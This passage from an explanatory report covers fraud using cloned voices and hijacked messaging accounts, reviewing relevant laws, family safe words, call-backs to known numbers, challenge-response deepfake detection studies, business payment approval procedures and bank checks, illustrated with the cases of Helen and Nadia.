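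Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, goes further. According to Afterlife AI's *ELVIS Act Explained* (2026), an AI company's guide, it treats a person's voice as property and lets that person sue anyone who distributes a tool built to clone it. A general-purpose service could argue that it did not build its tool to copy anyone in particular. The right to sue belongs to the person whose voice was copied, which in a case like Helen's would be Katie, even though Helen lost the money.

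Two federal bills take different approaches:

- The NO FAKES Act would create a national right over AI replicas of a person's voice and likeness, with platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work, according to Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee then voted to advance it, as PYMNTS's *Senate Judiciary Committee Advances NO FAKES Act* (2026) reports.
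- The AI Fraud Accountability Act, introduced in March 2026, is aimed at the fraudsters. It would make digital impersonation with intent to defraud a federal crime, with up to three years in prison. Biometric Update says it would also have a government working group develop advice on detecting and tracing such impersonations.

Denmark is also moving to give people legal control over deepfakes of themselves (McConvey, 2026, *Denmark moves to give people legal control over deepfake likenesses*). Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio to mark the output so that software can identify it as artificial. The article does not require WhatsApp or Helen's phone to look for the mark.

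## Safe words, call-backs and payment approvals

Consent checks, watermarks and account bans depend on an AI company, and a fraudster can choose a company that uses none of them. Helen can check more directly whether Katie sent the request, even if she doesn't know how the voice was made. She can ask for a safe word, ask a personal question or ring Katie herself, and a business can require a second person to approve a payment. Most of these checks work as well against a human mimic or a stolen recording as against a voice clone.

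### Agreeing on a safe word

A safe word is a password that relatives say aloud. Starling Bank's *Safe Phrases*, written to support a British government campaign against fraud, describes a procedure along these lines:

1. Relatives choose a phrase that is random but easy to remember, and share it in person.
2. Anyone who has to write it down uses paper, not a phone or computer.
3. A relative who gets an urgent request for money asks the caller for the phrase.
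4. If the caller can't give it, the relative hangs up, pays nothing and contacts the real person another way.
5. The family changes the phrase now and again, and immediately if an outsider may have learned it.

This assumes that the fraudster doesn't know the phrase, that Katie can recall it when she is frightened, and that Helen thinks to ask.

Advice differs on where to keep the safe word. Cybercrime Magazine's *Deepfakes And Vishing Scams* (2026) recommends a password manager for people who might forget it. This is a reasonable compromise, since taking over a WhatsApp account doesn't open the password manager. Codefinity, an online learning site, suggests agreeing on the word in the family group chat. This is a bad choice because a fraudster who links a device to any one relative's account, or gets hold of its backup, could search the old messages for "safe word".

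Using the phrase can also expose it. If Helen asks, "Is it the one about the penguin?", she gives away part of it. A fraudster could also ring Katie using a clone of Helen's voice, claim to have forgotten the phrase, and then use Katie's answer to fool Helen, so Katie should never remind anyone of it by phone or chat. Starling suggests asking for the phrase on another platform if the caller can't give it, but typing it there leaves a copy, so the family would then need a new one.

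Software can verify a caller without a reusable password. In *CallShield*, the two phones share a secret key that neither sends during a call. Each call uses a new 64-bit random number, and the caller's phone computes a reply from that number and the key. A recorded reply won't work on the next call because the number will be different. Few people could do that calculation in their heads, so families have to rely on a phrase and replace it after use.

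### Whether safe words work

Malwarebytes' *2026 AI Scams* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,500 adults in the US, the UK, Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Although 81% worried about someone stealing their family's likeness, only 18% had created a family code word. The survey did not measure how many of their relatives remembered it.

*Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examines how blind and low-vision people prove their identity to government services. One participant described a neighbour who lost $15,000 to a fake family emergency, and the participant's family later agreed on code words. A spoken code word suits people who can't inspect a video for flaws or easily compare digits on a screen.

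The participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw code words as the only immediate defence against cloned calls like the ones they had received, but the experiment did not test code words. A reader commented on an FTC page in 2023 that callers posing as her grandson hang up when she asks for the family's code sentence. This is encouraging, but people whose code word failed are probably less likely to recommend the idea.

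The National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Why Your Family and Coworkers Need a Safe Word* says a safe word can "stop AI-empowered scams in their tracks," but no published trial appears to have measured how much money safe words save. Starling's records are unlikely to provide that figure, because the bank says its customers have not reported voice cloning as a problem.

Researchers could run such a trial without frightening anyone badly. They could ask half the families in a group to agree on a safe word, then send every family a mild simulated request for money some months later. They could then count how many people asked for the word, how many genuine relatives had forgotten it, and how many people would have paid.

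The FBI recommended a secret family word in May 2025 and repeated the advice in a December 2025 warning. In that warning, it also told people to listen closely to a caller's tone and word choice, because real and cloned voices "can sound nearly identical." But if the voices are that similar, listening is a poor test, as the experiments with cloned voices also suggest. It can even do harm if Helen notices nothing wrong and assumes she has verified the caller.

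The FBI's July 2026 warning about criminals who pose as its staff includes the advice to listen to the voice but not the advice to agree on a secret word. A family's secret word would not identify a real FBI agent, and neither would listening, since most people have never heard the agent's voice.

### Asking something only Katie would know

A personal question needs no preparation. Helen should ask about something that happened in person, that they both remember, and that nobody has posted online or mentioned in a chat. An open question, such as what they ate at her grandmother's on Sunday, is better than one with a yes-or-no answer, which a fraudster could guess half the time.

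Asking a question exposes a voice note or staged video made in advance, because a recording can't answer. A live caller may be able to answer, depending on how much they know. In the Ferrari case, the question was about a recent book recommendation, which the caller apparently had no way to look up.

A fraudster who has hijacked an account can search years of messages for the answer. A two-minute pause to search would look normal in a typed chat but odd on a call, so Helen should ask aloud if she can. The fraudster could also dodge the question by crying or complaining that there is no time, as the real Katie might.

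Some fraudsters get the victim to supply the name of the person to impersonate. *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults* quotes people in Hong Kong who received "guess who I am" calls. One caller kept saying "uncle, uncle" and wouldn't say who was speaking, so that the man would guess a name. If Helen says, "Katie, is that you?", she gives the caller a name to use.

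Asking two questions makes guessing harder but also rejects more honest people. Suppose Katie would answer 90% of Helen's questions correctly and a fraudster would answer 10%. If Helen requires two correct answers, the fraudster's chance of passing falls to 1%, but Katie's falls to 81%. These figures hold only if knowing one answer doesn't help with the other, which is wrong for a fraudster who has read the whole chat.

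### Calling back on a known number

To call back, Helen ends the conversation and rings Katie over the ordinary phone network, using a number Helen had before the request arrived. The Northern Territory Government's *AI voice cloning increases 'Hi Mum' scam risk* recommends calling a known number but does not mention safe words. The FBI also advises people to confirm a contact's new number through a channel they have already verified.

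If a fraudster has registered Katie's WhatsApp account on another phone, a WhatsApp call to Katie will ring on that phone. An ordinary call normally still reaches Katie's own phone, because the fraudster needed only her verification code, not her SIM card. If the fraudster has also taken over her phone number, Helen needs another way to reach her, such as through her workplace or flatmate.

An incoming call is no substitute for a call-back, even if Katie's name appears on the screen. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* tested ten simulated scams on 3,000 people at a university without warning them. Some entered a sequence of Social Security digits, and those who answered a follow-up survey said the company's caller ID had helped convince them, according to ASU News' *Study reveals how phone phishing catches its prey* (2019). Caller ID can be false, but when Helen dials the number herself,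 the network connects her to whoever holds it.

Fraudsters try to prevent this call. Arshad reports that the man who claimed to have kidnapped Deborah Del Mastro's daughter asked Del Mastro whether anyone was with her and ordered her to leave the house at once. A victim who is afraid to hang up can ring the relative on a second phone, or pass someone a note asking them to do it.

For organisations, a fixed rule can be simpler than verifying each request. The US Justice Department says staff of its Criminal Division will not contact the public through SMS, Telegram, Signal or WhatsApp to ask for money. Anyone who gets such a message can stop replying without investigating who sent it. A family could adopt its own rule, such as never paying a new account until two relatives have spoken to the person who needs the money.

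### Unusual requests during a call

Voice-conversion software copies ordinary speech well but may struggle if the speaker whispers or covers their mouth. A challenge-response call exploits this weakness. *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) describes an automated version:

1. Software asks the caller to state their name, and records the answer.
2. It plays a random instruction, such as to knock three times during an introduction.
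3. It records the response and checks how quickly it came, whether it sounds real, whether the caller did the task, and whether the voice is the same.
4. If the response fails any of these checks, the software drops the call and shows the recipient why.

For *PITCH* (2024), Mittal, Jakobsson and colleagues recorded 100 people speaking normally and in up to 20 unusual ways, then converted the recordings into other participants' voices. They measured detection with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that software rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine clip. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing.

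The AUC was 56.0% for ordinary speech. It averaged 74.4% for the full set of requests and 88.7% for the ten best, but the 88.7% is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose those ten for their results on the same recordings.

They also asked people to judge a harder set of clips, half of them fake. Listeners gave an answer, saw the software's result and could then change their answer.

| What the speaker had to do | Correct without software | Correct after seeing its verdict |
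|---|---|---|
| Speak normally | 52.2% | 66.7% |
| Say foreign words | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| Whisper | 69.6% | 78.1% |
| Speak in a high pitch | 84.5% | 90.5% |
| Cup a hand over the mouth | 84.9% | 91.2% |
| Speak over instrumental music | 89.2% | 94.6% |

Helen wouldn't need to install anything to ask Katie to cup a hand over her mouth. The listeners had a short introduction to the requests, though, so someone who has never heard how a real voice sounds during them may do worse. Seeing the software's verdict raised the listeners' average accuracy from 72.6% to 79.4%, still below the 87.7% the software achieved alone. Listeners corrected 45.4% of their mistakes when the software was right, but abandoned 29.8% of their correct answers when it was wrong.

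These results may not last. Six of the nine requests tested in *Deepfake CAPTCHA* were ineffective against the newer voice converter used by Mittal and colleagues, who did not test commercial products such as ElevenLabs. Voice software has also improved since 2024. Some requests are hard even for honest callers. Reviewers judged that only 43% of genuine speakers had managed to talk while holding their noses. Mittal and colleagues intended the method mainly for banks and other call centres, and they note that families can often protect themselves by calling back or asking personal questions.

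On a video call, Helen could ask the caller to turn their head or cover part of their face. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026) tested such requests in 108 live sessions with six volunteers and two face-swapping programs. The study's detection software had an AUC of 87.8% when people sat still and 98.8% when it averaged its scores across several random movements.

Covering the face made one program, FaceFusion, harder to detect. The AUC fell from 91.0% when the person sat still to 84.0% when they covered their face, probably because FaceFusion has a feature that keeps hands in front of the face looking natural. The researchers did not test this by turning the feature off. Slower responses were another clue, with a median of 3.1 seconds in genuine sessions against 4.0 and 3.6 seconds with the two programs, although a slow connection could cause the same delay.

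The complete system, which ran on a server with a powerful graphics card, missed two of the 72 attacks and rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. Firc and colleagues did not test whether someone like Helen would notice the flaws by eye.

Like voice detectors, all these requests look only for signs of synthesis, so a good human mimic would pass.

### How the checks fare against the three attacks

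| Check | New account | Hijacked account | Live cloned call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe word | Works if it has stayed secret | Fails if the word is in the chats or a backup | Works if it has stayed secret and Helen asks |
| Personal question | Works if the answer is not online | Needs a fact that nobody wrote in the chat | Stops a recording, but not a well-informed caller |
| Ordinary call to a known number | Works if Katie answers | Works unless the thief also has the phone number | Works if Helen hangs up first |
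| Unusual request | Cannot test typed messages | Cannot test typed messages | May expose a synthetic voice or face |
| Second approver | Works if the approver checks the request independently | Same, using a channel outside the account | Same, after the call has ended |

Calling back is the strongest general check because its success depends little on how much the fraudster knows or how good the voice is. However, the real person may not answer.

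### Helen's decision before five o'clock

"Katie" has sent the tearful voice note and asked for £3,800. Helen replies that she needs their phrase before she can help. "Katie" answers, "Mum, I can't think, please, there's no time."

A fraudster might write that, but so might a daughter who has just injured a cyclist. Suppose one in ten such requests is genuine, Katie would remember the phrase 80% of the time, and a fraudster would know it 1% of the time. A correct phrase would make the request about 90% likely to be genuine. Without it, the chance would be about 2%, so a parent could reasonably refuse to pay but shouldn't ignore the possibility that the request is genuine.

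The safe phrase would be much less useful if the family had agreed on it in a chat. If half of fraudsters could read that chat, a request that came with the correct phrase would have only about a 15% chance of being genuine.

Helen writes that she will be back in fifteen minutes and rings Katie's usual number. It goes to voicemail, which is little help because the story about a broken phone had already explained why Katie wouldn't answer. She then rings Katie's flatmate and her own husband, though she was asked not to tell him. The flatmate says Katie is in a lecture and goes to fetch her, which ends the fraud.

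If the accident had been real, the flatmate might not have known about it. Helen could then ask where Katie was and which lawyer was helping her, look up the public numbers for the police station and the law firm herself, and ring them. If the firm confirmed it was acting for Katie, Helen could pay it using details she got during that call. If nobody could confirm the story by five o'clock, she would still not pay the account in the message. She could travel to Katie or keep ringing.

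If the real Katie is on a borrowed phone and has forgotten the phrase, she could help her mother, Helen, check by telling her to ring the police station's public number and ask for Katie. The family could also agree on two people for anyone in trouble to contact, ideally ones whose numbers Katie knows by heart. Refusing to let Helen check would be a stronger warning sign than forgetting the phrase.

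If the fraudster had hijacked Katie's account, the ordinary call would probably have settled the matter at once, since her phone would still be working. In a live call with a cloned voice, the hard part would be hanging up, but Helen could say, "I'm going to ring you straight back," without accusing anyone of lying.

Codefinity argues that "Real emergencies survive a 60-second delay." The principle is sound when the caller wants money, though reaching a busy flatmate may take longer than a minute. If the caller says someone is in physical danger, Helen should ring the emergency services.

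### A supplier's new bank details

Nadia pays the bills at an engineering company. A fraudster hijacks the WhatsApp account of Tom, an account manager at one of the company's suppliers, and clones his voice from old messages. The fraudster then uses the cloned voice to send Nadia a voice note from Tom's usual account, saying his firm has changed banks and asking her to pay today's £86,000 invoice into the new bank account.

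The company's procedure has five steps:

1. Nadia finds the supplier's phone number in the signed contract. She doesn't use one from the chat or the new invoice.
2. She rings the finance department and asks for the current account number without reading out the one she has. A busy employee might confirm a number without checking it, but can't supply the fraudster's number by accident.
3. She records whom she spoke to and attaches the original voice note to the payment request.
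4. Omar, the second approver, checks both. For a large payment, he rings the supplier himself.
5. The payment system holds the first payment to any new account until the next working day.

Nadia discovers the fraud at the second step, because the supplier's finance department has not changed banks.

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) recommends this kind of confirmation through a separate channel, arguing that a fraudster would have to compromise both channels at once. It does not test the method. The argument also depends on who chooses the second channel. At Fideuram, the fraudsters supplied the phone call and emails that seemed to confirm the request.

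A second approver adds little protection if they trust the first one's decision. If two approvers, Nadia and Omar, each independently catch 70% of frauds, only 9% get past both. If Omar checks only that Nadia has approved the payment, 30% get through.

Tom's request may be genuine. His firm could have changed banks on a Friday afternoon, when the finance department was closed and he had lost his phone. Nadia would still wait until Monday, and her company might owe a late fee. The contract can prevent a dispute by stating that new bank details take effect only after a call to the number on file.

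The procedure also has to apply to the managing director. If a familiar voice demands an immediate payment, Nadia needs permission to hang up and ring back. Xavier suggests requiring the person who makes an unusual request to approve a notification on their phone or quote a one-time code. Fraudsters can sometimes defeat this by sending notifications until a tired employee accepts one, or by tricking someone into revealing the code.

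Training staff to be suspicious is not enough. In the phone-call trial by Figueiredo and colleagues, the strongest warning failed with a third of the people who received it. A payment system that requires a second approval before releasing money doesn't depend on an employee remembering their training.

### The last checks, at the bank

If Helen decides to pay, her bank has a chance to interrupt her outside the encrypted chat. A check called Confirmation of Payee, used by British banks, compares the payee name she enters with the name on the receiving account. She would get a warning if the fraudster had told her to pay "Katie Marsh" but the account belonged to someone else. The check would not help if she entered the real account holder's name, thinking it was the lawyer's. The fraudster could also prepare her for a warning by saying the lawyer uses a business account in another name.

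The check can also fail for technical reasons. Which?, the British consumer group, found that some Starling customers were not getting these warnings. Three of eight Which? employees who deliberately entered a wrong name saw no warning. The bank confirmed a fault that began on 12 October 2020, lasted 31 days and mostly affected Android users.

Bank staff can ask about the story behind a payment. In Hong Kong, a bank employee saved a parent HK$200,000 by suggesting a call to the daughter. The exact question matters. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (2026) describes a test in which an AI bank agent rings a customer to ask whether they authorised an $8,400 transfer. Helen could truthfully answer yes to that question, because she had authorised hers.

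Under one version of its instructions, the agent should not approve the transfer on the customer's words alone if their voice suggests pressure. Helen would sound upset in a real emergency too, so it is better to ask whether she has spoken to Katie on Katie's usual number. Staff could also ask where she got the account details and whether anyone told her to keep the payment secret. A fraudster may have coached her to lie, but having to invent a cover story for the bank gives a customer another reason to doubt the request.

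A delay gives Helen time to reach Katie after the five o'clock deadline. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Holding every payment would also delay rent and money for genuine emergencies, so a bank needs a reason to pick out Helen's, such as a new payee and an unusually large sum.

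UK Finance credits warnings during payment and public campaigns for much of the fall in scams that impersonate police or bank staff. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because fraudsters and banks changed other practices over the same years. A fake family emergency may also be harder to interrupt than a fake call from the bank, because Helen believes she is protecting her daughter.

If Helen realises after paying that she has been deceived, she can reach her bank in the UK by dialling 159 instead of any number the fraudster gave her. The bank may be able to stop the money before it moves to another account, but this is much less likely if she paid in cryptocurrency from her own digital wallet.
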